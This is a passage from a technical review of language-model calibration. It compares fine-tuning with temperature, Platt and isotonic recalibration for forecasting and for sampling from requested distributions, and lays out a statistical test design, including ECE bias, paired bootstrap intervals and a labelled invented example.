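Isotonic regression improved the untrained 8-billion-parameter model more than training did, and matched training for the larger model. The remaining gaps of 0.002 and 0.003 are very small, and Dai and colleagues give no intervals for them. AUROC rose by 0.030 and 0.016, so training probably did improve discrimination a little. But 83% of the test questions resolved to "No", so a constant forecast of 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141. None of these models did much better than that, while the average human forecast scored 0.061.

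The paper's own method is a separate 1-billion-parameter model that takes the question and the first model's forecast as input and returns a corrected probability. It was trained on outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts. Because its input includes the question, it can add resolution. It brought the untrained models to 0.137 and 0.133, and the trained ones to 0.136 and 0.132. This shrinks the trained forecasters' advantage to 0.001, less than the variation between runs of the correcting model.

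Dai and colleagues also tested the corrections and the trained models on 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi, without refitting. The corrections transferred badly. Isotonic regression left the Brier score of Qwen3-8B at 0.258 and worsened that of Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.244. Training was no more dependable. OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than its base model, Qwen3-8B (0.244 against 0.258), and a higher AUROC, but Future-as-a-label-32B had a worse Brier score than its base model, Qwen3-32B (0.258 against 0.238), and a lower AUROC (0.638 against 0.651). Fitting a new correction to Kalshi outcomes could fix the scale of Future-as-a-label-32B's probabilities but not its lower AUROC.

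## Training a model to sample from a requested distribution

The experiments so far test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can also mean that when a user requests a random draw from a stated distribution, the model's outputs occur in the right proportions. For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, about 700 of 1,000 separate answers should be "heads". No single answer is right or wrong, so a model that does well at this may still be badly overconfident about trivia.

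In this case, the experimenter chooses the target distribution and knows the correct probabilities exactly, so they can measure how much of the error can be removed by adjusting the temperature and how much requires training.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

People use language models to simulate survey respondents and generate synthetic data, which works only if repeated answers vary in the right proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for single draws from a distribution with a 70% chance of option A and a 30% chance of option B. Nearly all of the 200 answers were A. When they swapped the percentages, the answers switched to B, so the model was responding to the percentages but not sampling from the requested distribution.

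GPT-4o could describe such distributions much better than it could sample from them. Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 to 1. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for single draws and 0.03 when the model listed the probabilities in one answer. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models can turn a random seed in the prompt into a draw from the target distribution, but sample poorly without one.

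Post-training makes the problem worse. In one series of OLMo-2 models, Jang and colleagues found that the distance rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Applying a single temperature undid most of DPO's damage to confidence on multiple-choice questions, so it is a natural thing to try here too.

### Soft and hard targets

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) compared temperature with two kinds of fine-tuning in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They tested 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt names a distribution and its parameters and requests one random number. For training, the researchers convert the distribution into a finite list of written numbers, each with a probability $P(y)$.

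Soft-target training gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. If the model has written the text $s$ so far, the target for the next token $v$ is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total } P(y) \text{ of answers that begin with } s \text{ followed by } v}{\text{total } P(y) \text{ of answers that begin with } s}.$$

Suppose the answer should be 1 with probability 0.2, 12 with probability 0.3 and 25 with probability 0.5, and the model writes one digit per token. The first digit should then be 1 or 2, each with probability 0.5. After a 1, the answer should end with probability 0.4 or continue to a 2 with probability 0.6. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these target probabilities and the model's.

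Hard-target training instead draws many numbers from the distribution and treats each as the correct answer. One draw gives little information about the distribution, but log loss is a proper scoring rule, so over many draws the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each number its target probability. Hard-target training took 1,988 steps, compared with 189 for soft-target training. When Baldelli and colleagues gave four models about 2,000 steps of soft-target training, the two methods worked about equally well for sampling.

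Both methods train a LoRA adapter on 24 families of distributions, including the normal, binomial and exponential. The main test has 36 prompts, covering 12 other families with three parameter settings each. Some test families, such as a normal distribution cut off at both ends, resemble training families. Others, such as a mixture with four separate peaks, are quite new.

The researchers took 1,000 independent draws per prompt and measured the Wasserstein distance,

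$$W_1 = \frac{|d_1 - t_1| + |d_2 - t_2| + \dots + |d_n - t_n|}{n},$$

where $d_k$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ valid draws and $t_k$ is the value at the same position in the target distribution, with a share $(k-0.5)/n$ of the probability below it. This is the average distance the draws would have to move to match the target. They divided it by the width of the target's middle 90%, averaged the result within each family and took the median over families. On this scale, a perfect sampler would score about 0.01 for a normal distribution, because 1,000 draws never match it exactly.

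### Seven temperatures

Baldelli and colleagues sampled every untrained model at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. The table shows most of the results for Qwen3-14B, alongside the trained versions at $T = 1$.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Valid outputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, $T = 0.5$ | 95.0% | 0.307 |
| Untrained, $T = 1$ | 95.5% | 0.246 |
| Untrained, $T = 2$ | 91.6% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, $T = 3$ | under 30% | 0.209 |
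| Soft-target training | 99.8% | 0.097 |
| Hard-target training | 99.9% | 0.116 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 removed 15% of the error, while training removed 61% with soft targets and 53% with hard ones. Most models kept their share of valid outputs up to a temperature of 1.5. At $T = 3$ no model produced more than 30% valid numbers, and at $T = 5$ almost none were valid. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), an earlier study of simulated coin flips, stops at 1.5 because the model began to return random text above that.

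A program could discard invalid outputs at a high temperature and sample again, but its error at $T = 3$ would still be 0.209, because the error already counts only valid outputs. The error also becomes unreliable when few outputs are valid. For example, Qwen3-4B had an error of 0.000 at $T = 5$, where it produced almost no valid numbers.

### The best temperature for each prompt

A single temperature may suit some distributions better than others, so Baldelli and colleagues also picked the best of the seven temperatures for each prompt after seeing the results. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows roughly the most that adjusting the temperature could achieve.

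| Model | Untrained, $T = 1$ | Best temperature per prompt | Soft-target | Hard-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.296 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.226 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.322 | 0.213 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.590 | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.370 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.183 |
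| Gemma-3-12B | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.5 | 18.7 | 0.339 | 0.260 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 | 0.429 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Both kinds of training beat the best temperature on ten of the twelve models. The untrained Llama models' very large errors come from a few enormous numbers, which makes the improvement from training look larger than it is.

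The two exceptions are small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B. Qwen3-0.6B did better with the best temperature than with either kind of training, but at most 9.5% of its untrained outputs were valid at any temperature, so its score without training is based on few draws. After training, about 75% of its outputs were valid. Gemma-3-1B did better with the best temperature than with one kind of training, but worse than with the other.

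For Qwen3-14B, training outperforms the best temperature by only 0.036 with soft targets and 0.017 with hard ones, and the 95% intervals overlap. A temperature chosen with hindsight therefore achieves most of the improvement for this model. Stronger evidence for training comes from models such as Qwen3-8B and from the consistency of the result across models.

The comparison probably favours temperature scaling. Its figure is a median over prompts, while the others are medians over family averages, and one very bad prompt can raise a family's average. Choosing the lowest of seven noisy measurements also makes the best temperature look better than it is. However, a finer search between the seven values might have found slightly better temperatures.

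### Why changing the temperature is not enough

Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's token probabilities but never changes which token is most likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Raising the temperature moves that probability towards 50% and lowering it moves it towards 100%, so no temperature can bring it below 50%. Training reduced it to 4.1%.

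A user may also want to exclude the model's most common kind of output. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, trained a model to write a third of its mathematics solutions in each of Spanish, Hindi and French, and none in English or Chinese. Before training, it wrote almost all of them in English. Their reinforcement learning method gives more reward to responses in languages that are too rare among the samples, and the trained model came close to the requested mix. But in mathematics and programming, models trained this way were typically 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than models trained only for correctness.

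Even when the model ranks the options correctly, the necessary temperature may be unusable. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's top two logits could differ by 14 or more. Turning a difference of 14 into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of $14/\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 17. The same temperature applies to every other token in the vocabulary. If 100,000 of them had logits 30 below the top token's, together they would become about 16,000 times as likely as the top token, and the model would write nonsense.

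Limiting the model to valid outcomes would prevent nonsensical outputs, but a single temperature still couldn't fit most target distributions, because a distribution over six outcomes has five independent probabilities. When Arabi and colleagues restricted their untrained model to valid outcomes at the usual temperature, its error on unfamiliar distributions hardly changed (0.600 compared with 0.589).

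Numbers with several digits are also difficult for temperature scaling. The digits may need to be more random while the decimal point and the end of the number stay predictable, but raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for all of them. Soft-target training sets the right probabilities at each position separately.

Training a model only to spread out its answers doesn't solve the problem either. Baldelli and colleagues tested an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues that trains on lists of equally likely answers, such as fruits, dates and numbers. It reduced Qwen3-14B's error to 0.196, about the same as setting the temperature to 3, but 95% of its outputs were valid. Soft-target training on distributions of many shapes reduced the error to 0.097 in about a seventh as many steps.

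### A second comparison with hindsight

Arabi and colleagues ran a similar control on a model that they trained with GRPO. For a response with outcome $x$, the reward is

$$2\,\bigl(q(x) - \hat{p}(x)\bigr),$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability of that outcome and $\hat{p}(x)$ is its share among the other responses to the same prompt. An outcome therefore earns a positive reward if it is too rare and a negative one if it is too common.

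The evaluation used 100 targets from five families that were absent from training. The error is the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws. MMLU and IFEval, a test of instruction following, show whether training damaged other abilities.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
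| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Choosing the best temperature in hindsight removed 19% of the error, and reinforcement learning removed 36%. Part of that difference may come from the prompts, because the test prompts listed the valid outcomes and the training prompts didn't. When Arabi and colleagues retrained the model on prompts with such lists, the training removed 24% of the error, not much more than temperature did.

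Training had a much larger advantage over changing the temperature on new prompts from tasks it had covered. The best of four temperatures left an error of 0.25 on both urn draws and opinion-survey answers, while training reduced the error to 0.04 for the urn draws and 0.03 for the survey answers. As with the biological hypotheses, the advantage of training therefore depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the training data.

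### When the training is worth its cost

If a user can write down the distribution, an ordinary random number generator uses less compute and samples from it exactly. Baldelli and colleagues see more use for training in requests such as "tell me a random city", where nobody has listed the valid answers or their probabilities. When they requested a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B output Wednesday 80% of the time before this training. Afterward, the most common day came up roughly 40% of the time, still far above the one in seven expected from a uniform choice.

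Soft-target training preserved or improved next-token prediction on ordinary text for 11 of the 12 models, so the greater variety doesn't come from severe flattening of all the model's probabilities. But this check can't rule out mild flattening, because chat models are often overconfident and a temperature slightly above 1 might improve their predictions too.

The clearest cost was in arithmetic. The table shows the share of 100 GSM8K problems that four of the models solved.

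| Model | Untrained | Soft-target | Hard-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 2% | 3% |

Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but GPT-OSS-20B lost almost all of its ability to solve these problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may teach models to stop reasoning. Soft-target training also made GPT-OSS-20B worse at following a format, reducing the share of its multiple-choice questions with a valid layout from 100% to 21%.

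Changing the temperature would not have affected the arithmetic scores, because the test always used the model's most likely token. Users of the trained adapter could avoid the drop in scores by switching it off for other tasks, much as Kapoor and colleagues use their adapter only to judge answers. This is harder when a single request requires both reasoning and a random choice.

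## How to design a test that separates the two

A fair test gives the untrained model its own correction before comparing it with the tuned one. The null hypothesis is that, once each model has its own fitted correction, the tuned model scores no better than the untrained one:

$$H_0:\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_0(c_0)-o)^2\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_1(c_1)-o)^2\bigr].$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the untrained and tuned models' confidences in the same answer, $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the corrections fitted to each model, and $o$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. Rejecting the hypothesis means concluding that the gap in the gain identity is above zero. A large fall in raw ECE is not evidence against the hypothesis.

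The procedure has eight steps:

1. Divide the labelled questions into training, development, calibration and test sets, and set aside one whole domain.
2. Write down the main score, the type of correction and the smallest gap that would matter in practice.
3. Train the tuned model and the control models, each with at least five random seeds.
4. Have the untrained and the tuned model answer the calibration and test questions, and record every model's confidence in both sets of answers.
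5. For each model and each set of answers, fit a Platt correction on the calibration questions.
6. Apply the corrections to the test questions and compute the Brier score, the AUROC and a calibration error.
7. Resample the questions, refit the corrections and recompute the gap to get its interval.
8. Repeat the comparison in the domain set aside, once with corrections from the original domain and once with corrections from the new one.

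### Each model at its own best temperature

The idea behind the null hypothesis comes from image classification. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues compared ways of averaging the predictions of several networks in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020). They argue that log-likelihoods (log loss with the sign reversed) are comparable only when each model is at its optimal temperature. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods can be arbitrary.

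One example is test-time augmentation, which averages a model's predictions over altered copies of an image. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it made ensembles of ResNet50 networks look worse at the default temperature but improved them at the optimal temperatures. Several Bayesian methods had also seemed to improve on ordinary networks, but most of the difference disappeared once every model had its own temperature, so much of the apparent benefit of the training method was a difference of scale.

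Ashukha and colleagues call the score at the optimal temperature the "calibrated log-likelihood". Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, used it to compare training methods for the language model RoBERTa. They trained on one dataset, tested on another and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

A single temperature can't fully correct a model that tends to answer "True" to everything, so Platt scaling is the better default for confidence in a single answer. It has to be applied to the logit, since Berta and colleagues found that applying it directly to probabilities gave worse results than no correction on one large collection of tabular data. The experimenter can repeat the analysis with beta calibration or isotonic regression. If the gap shrinks a lot, Platt scaling had left some of the untrained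 model's scale error uncorrected.

The experimenter also has to fit the coefficients, since a fixed multiplier like the one in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* may be a bad choice.

Calibrated log-likelihood doesn't separate better confidence from better answers. In the image experiments, its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, higher than before temperature scaling. A test of confidence therefore has to control for accuracy in some other way.

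### Scoring both models on the same answers

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's answers as well as its confidence. Confidence in an answer is a forecast of whether that answer is right, so two models that answer differently are forecasting different events. Ashukha and colleagues therefore reject any direct comparison of two models' AUROCs for detecting their own mistakes.

Suppose that before training, a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right with a confidence of 0.90, 20 wrong with the same confidence, and 20 wrong with a confidence of 0.30. Its AUROC is 0.75. Training then teaches it the answers to the 20 low-confidence questions, and it now answers them with a confidence of 0.90. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but its AUROC falls to 0.50, which is chance level, because the remaining mistakes have the same confidence as the correct answers.

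The problem is smaller when fine-tuning hardly changes accuracy. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini changed its accuracy by 0.01, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.03. But two models with equal accuracy may still answer different questions correctly.

The experimenter shows both models the same questions and proposed answers, and records each model's P(True) for each answer. Both models are then scored against the same outcomes, so the uncertainty term cancels in the difference between their Brier scores, and their AUROCs are comparable. It is best to run the test twice, once with the untrained model's answers and once with the tuned model's. A model trained on the untrained model's graded mistakes may have learned to recognise those particular mistakes, and the second run would reveal this.

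The answer must also appear in the same part of the prompt for both models, or the effect of its placement could be mistaken for an effect of training. Models are more confident in an answer shown as their own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this effect was even larger for written percentages (18 percentage points) and verbal ratings such as "high" (27 points) than for P(True).

Fixed answers are harder to use when a model writes its confidence at the end of a long response, as with RLCR. The experimenter can insert the fixed reasoning and answer and let the model write only what follows, but a poor score may then mean only that the inserted text is unlike the model's own. Scores on each model's own answers also belong in the results because users care about the model's confidence in the answers it gives them, though these scores can't settle the null hypothesis.

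Even when the answers are fixed, a model can get better at judging them by learning facts. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of Llama's answers to MMLU questions were right. Qwen did better than Llama itself, probably because it knows more of the answers (its MMLU accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 78.3%). The two models did about equally well when they saw only the questions. A tuned model that has learned more about medicine will likewise judge medical answers better, even if its training had nothing to do with confidence.

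### The arms

Each arm provides a different explanation for a better score, which the tuned model has to beat.

| Arm | How to build it | What it rules out if the tuned model does better |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, raw | Read the confidence as it is | Nothing by itself, but it gives the raw gain |
| Untrained, recalibrated | Fit Platt scaling | A change of scale |
| Tuned, raw and recalibrated | Fit the same type of correction | (The raw version shows the scale error that training left) |
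| Constant base rate | Give every answer the accuracy on the calibration set | A better overall level of confidence |
| Probe on the frozen model | Train a classifier on the untrained model's activations, with the same graded answers | Information that a classifier could already read |
| Tuning on the task alone | Train on correct answers to the same questions, with no confidence target | Better knowledge of the subject |
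| Tuning with shuffled correctness labels | Reassign the grades among the answers at random, then train as usual | Learning the format and the base rate |

The constant is the easiest arm to run, but many papers leave it out. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested it on an image classifier with 85% accuracy. They replaced every confidence with the mean accuracy on the calibration set, which left the answers unchanged.

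| Correction | ECE | Log loss | Brier (all classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The useless constant is the best method by ECE and accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge conclude that every calibration result should come with a proper score, and the table supports them. But the log loss exaggerates how bad the constant is. Chidambaram and Ge spread the remaining 15% of the probability evenly over the other 999 classes, so when the classifier was wrong, the true class had a probability of about 0.00015. Those cases contribute 1.31 of the constant's log loss of 1.45. If the constant is used only to forecast whether the chosen answer is right, its log loss is 0.42. The experimenter should therefore calculate the constant's score for the exact event being tested.

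The experimenter should try the probe on several layers and use the development set to choose among them. Kapoor and colleagues used only the last layer.

The task-only arm depends on the method under test. For RLCR, it is the ordinary RLVR model. When Xiao and colleagues tested calibration-aware fine-tuning, the training target was just the correct letter, so the task-only arm is nearly the same as the method, and any gain comes from training on the task.

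Shuffling the correctness labels keeps the prompts, the number of training steps and the share of right answers the same, but removes the link between each answer and its label. A model trained this way can still learn a sensible average confidence, which may be enough to produce a large fall in ECE. A second version shuffles the labels only within each subject, so the model can also learn which subjects are hard. The difference between this model and one trained on the true labels measures what the latter learned about individual answers.

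### Keeping the data apart

The training set is for fitting the weights, the development set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, the calibration set for fitting the corrections, and the test set for computing the final scores. Using the test set to choose settings, as Jin and colleagues appear to have done, gives the tuned model an advantage over the untrained one. The calibration set must also be new to the tuned model, because a model looks better calibrated on examples it trained on.

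Related items, such as two paraphrases of a question, several questions about one passage, or two results from one patient, have to stay in the same set. In *Lev-3B*, a study of a small model that detects faults in computer logs, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that dividing the logs by machine would have looked clean, but a fault that hit the whole cluster could have appeared in both training and test data. They keep related groups on one side of the split where the records allow it.

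Both sides should have the same label budget, though this is harder to arrange than it sounds. If the tuned model had 10,000 graded answers for training and 1,000 for its correction, the untuned model should have 11,000. Platt scaling gains little from that many, but a probe or a more flexible correction can benefit. The main comparison should fit both Platt corrections on the same 1,000 answers, and the other arms can use the rest.

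If the questions are about future events, the test questions should be later than all the others. They should also resolve after both models' training data end, since a model tuned on recent news may know more of the outcomes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits Platt scaling to a forecast made without a language model, using only past questions available at the time. Because some groups of questions have few past outcomes, it averages each group's two Platt parameters with the overall ones, giving the group's own parameters a weight of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is the group's number of past outcomes. On 4,974 questions, this baseline had a Brier score of 0.0757, isotonic regression had 0.0756, and the study's combination with a language model had 0.0732. The choice of correction barely affected the score, which makes the combination's lead more convincing.

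In the held-out domain, each model needs two alternative corrections. The first is fitted on the original domain and needs no new labels, so it could be deployed immediately. The second is fitted on labelled answers from the new domain, with cross-fitting as in the study of biological hypotheses, and shows the most that rescaling could achieve there. The two corrections can lead to opposite conclusions, because a model may lose its calibration in a new domain while keeping its discrimination, or the reverse.

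*Generalized Correctness Models* has an example of the first kind. Its general predictor had a better AUROC on a new dataset than a predictor trained on that dataset, but it needed a new correction to match the second predictor's ECE. Fitting that correction used 5% of the new data, or roughly 700 examples.

A temperature fitted on familiar data can fail on unfamiliar data. In the log study, Betthauser and colleagues kept one logging system out of training, calibration and model selection. On that system, their model made 2,105 confident misses and 84 confident false alarms. A temperature fitted on the other data removed almost all of the false alarms but left most of the misses. An average over both kinds of error would have hidden this difference.

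### Which scores to report, and in what order

The primary metric is a proper score after recalibration, here the Brier score, because the null hypothesis is about that score. The second is AUROC on fixed answers, which is a useful check on the Brier result because it doesn't depend on how well the corrections fit. Calibration error is the least important. It describes how far a model's raw confidence can be trusted, but after recalibration it is close to zero for both models and is mostly noise.

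That noise has a predictable size. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time, all its confidences lie close to 0.70, and the test has 1,000 items in ten equal bins. Each bin has 100 items, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 0.046. The average absolute error of a normal variable is 0.80 times its standard error, so the expected ECE is about 0.037, although the true error is zero. In general, for $n$ items in $B$ equal bins, it is roughly

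$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}.$$

| Test items | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model ($p = 0.70$, ten bins) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 |
| 4,000 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 |

The bias also differs between models. Suppose another perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time but gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.45. With 1,000 items, its expected ECE is about 0.029, because outcomes at 0.95 vary less. It would seem better calibrated than the first model, even though both are perfectly calibrated. For this reason, Ashukha and colleagues object to comparing ECEs between models.

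Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in ECE by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, drew artificial data from the curves, and compared the measured ECE with the true error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem for a test that recalibrates every model. They also used ECE to choose among three correction methods for each of ten networks, and the choice had the lowest estimated true error for only three networks. They made the right choice for seven networks when they used their own version of ECE, which puts equal numbers of items in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin.

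Bins can also make the error look too small, since overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) reports a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins for an ImageNet classifier after Platt scaling, and at least twice that with more bins. Using more bins hides less error but adds noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) bounds the total bias and derives the number of bins that minimises it.

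Kumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the expected noise from each bin. If bin $b$ has $n_b$ items, a mean confidence of $c_b$ and an accuracy of $a_b$, the squared calibration error is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(c_b-a_b)^2 - \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, the estimate with the subtraction averages about zero, and it can be negative on a given test. The number of test items it requires provably grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins as it does without the subtraction. The same formula gives a better estimate of the reliability term in the Brier score.

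Smooth ECE avoids bins altogether. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, average the errors of answers with similar confidence, using weights that fall off gradually with distance:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(o_i - c_i)\right| dt.$$

$K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. A wider curve always gives a lower or equal error, so the error equals the width at exactly one width. Smooth ECE uses that width, which leaves no setting to choose. A small change in confidence can make ECE jump if it crosses the edge of a bin, but it changes smooth ECE only slightly. Sampling noise still affects smooth ECE. Its expected value is 0.012 for a calibrated model that gives 0.70 to each of 1,000 answers.

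Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the smoothing width at 0.05 for the curves in their reliability diagrams, which has the advantage of treating every model alike. Smoothing is less suitable for written confidence, because models use few distinct numbers. Igoe and colleagues counted fewer than 100 different values among about 13,000 written probabilities per model. In such cases, Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest giving each value its own bin.

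### Intervals, seeds and sample size

Since both models judge the same answers, the test should compare them answer by answer. For answer $i$, let

$$d_i = (g_0(c_{0,i})-o_i)^2 - (g_1(c_{1,i})-o_i)^2.$$

The mean of the $d_i$ is the gap. Many answers are hard or easy for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation.

A paired bootstrap gives the interval. The experimenter draws calibration questions at random with replacement, refits both corrections, draws test questions in the same way, and computes the gap. Each draw should take whole groups of related items. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval, and the experimenter rejects the null hypothesis if the whole interval is above zero. Refitting matters most when the calibration set is small. Fitting $k$ numbers on $n$ examples adds roughly $k/(2n)$ to the log loss, so Platt scaling on 500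 examples adds about 0.002. The increase is about the same for both models, but it is larger for a flexible correction.

If there are too few labels for a separate calibration set, the experimenter can cross-fit the corrections on the test set. Ashukha and colleagues do this with five random splits and average the results, so that the outcome depends less on any one split.

Bootstrap intervals for ECE need more care because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, which inflates the ECE. For the calibrated model above, the ECE would average about 0.052 in the resampled data, compared with 0.037 in the original tests. When two ECEs are subtracted, this bias cancels only if it is equal for both. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions for differences in ECE, which is reasonable when the differences are as large as theirs.

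The bootstrap accounts for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs. To make a claim about a training method, the experimenter has to repeat the training and compute the gap for each run. The 95% interval for the mean gap extends 2.5 standard deviations either way with three runs and 1.2 with five.

The number of test answers depends on the standard deviation $s$ of the $d_i$ and the smallest gap $\delta$ that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% level,

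$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If $s$ is 0.2, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 3,100 answers, and a gap of 0.005 takes about 12,600. If the models mostly agree, $s$ may be nearer 0.1, which would cut these numbers to a quarter. A pilot with a few hundred answers is enough to estimate $s$.

### From results to conclusions

More than one row of this table can apply to the same experiment.

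| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The tuned model is better raw, but the recalibrated scores are equal | Training changed the scale, and Platt scaling would have done as well |
| The tuned model has a lower ECE but a worse recalibrated score | Training removed discrimination |
| The tuned model is better after recalibration on its own answers but not on fixed ones | Training improved or changed the answers, not the judgment of them |
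| The tuned model is better after recalibration on both sets of fixed answers, with a higher AUROC | Training improved discrimination, and the null hypothesis fails |
| As above, but the probe does equally well | The frozen model already contained the information |
| As above, but tuning on the task alone does equally well | The gain comes from knowledge of the subject |
| The model trained on shuffled labels does equally well | Training taught only the format or the base rate |
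| In a new domain, the tuned model leads with source corrections but not with target corrections | Its level of confidence transfers better, but its discrimination doesn't |
| In a new domain, the tuned model leads only with target corrections | Its discrimination transfers, but it needs new labels |
| The interval for the gap includes zero | Undecided, unless the interval also excludes every gap that would matter |

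An invented data set shows how the table works. A team fine-tunes a model on graded answers to medical questions, then tests it on 2,000 answers that the original model gave to other medical questions, 1,200 of which are right. The calibration set has the same shares of right answers as the test set, so Platt scaling fits exactly.

| Model | Raw confidence | Answers | Share right | Confidence after Platt scaling |
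|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 1,200 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Untrained | 0.80 | 800 | 45% | 0.45 |
| Tuned | 0.95 | 800 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Tuned | 0.50 | 1,200 | 40% | 0.40 |

The scores for all the arms, on the same 2,000 answers, are below.

| Arm | ECE, raw | Brier, raw | Brier, recalibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.29 | 0.312 | 0.225 | 0.63 |
| Tuned | 0.08 | 0.187 | 0.180 | 0.75 |
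| Constant 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the frozen model | 0.04 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Tuned on the task alone | 0.30 | 0.318 | 0.218 | 0.66 |
| Tuned with shuffled labels | 0.02 | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.53 |

The raw Brier score improves by 0.125. Recalibrating the untrained model would have improved the score by 0.087, about 70% as much. After both models are recalibrated, the gap between their scores is 0.045. The standard deviation of the $d_i$ is 0.19, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.036 to 0.054. Over five training runs, the gaps are 0.045, 0.049, 0.041, 0.034 and 0.046. The interval for their mean runs from 0.036 to 0.050, so the team rejects the null hypothesis.

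The control arms narrow down the possible reasons for the gap. The model trained on shuffled labels has the lowest ECE of any trained model, but its Brier score is no better than a constant prediction's, so learning the base rate can't explain the gap. Tuning on the task alone closes less than a fifth of it. The probe closes 0.025 of the 0.045, so more than half of the gain was available without changing the weights. The other 0.020 may have required fine-tuning, or just a better probe.

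The team then changes the answers that the models judge.

| Answers | Share right | Untrained, recalibrated Brier | Tuned, recalibrated Brier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model's | 60% | 0.225 | 0.180 | 0.045 |
| The tuned model's | 70% | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.030 |
| Each model's own | 60% and 70% | 0.225 | 0.176 | 0.049 |

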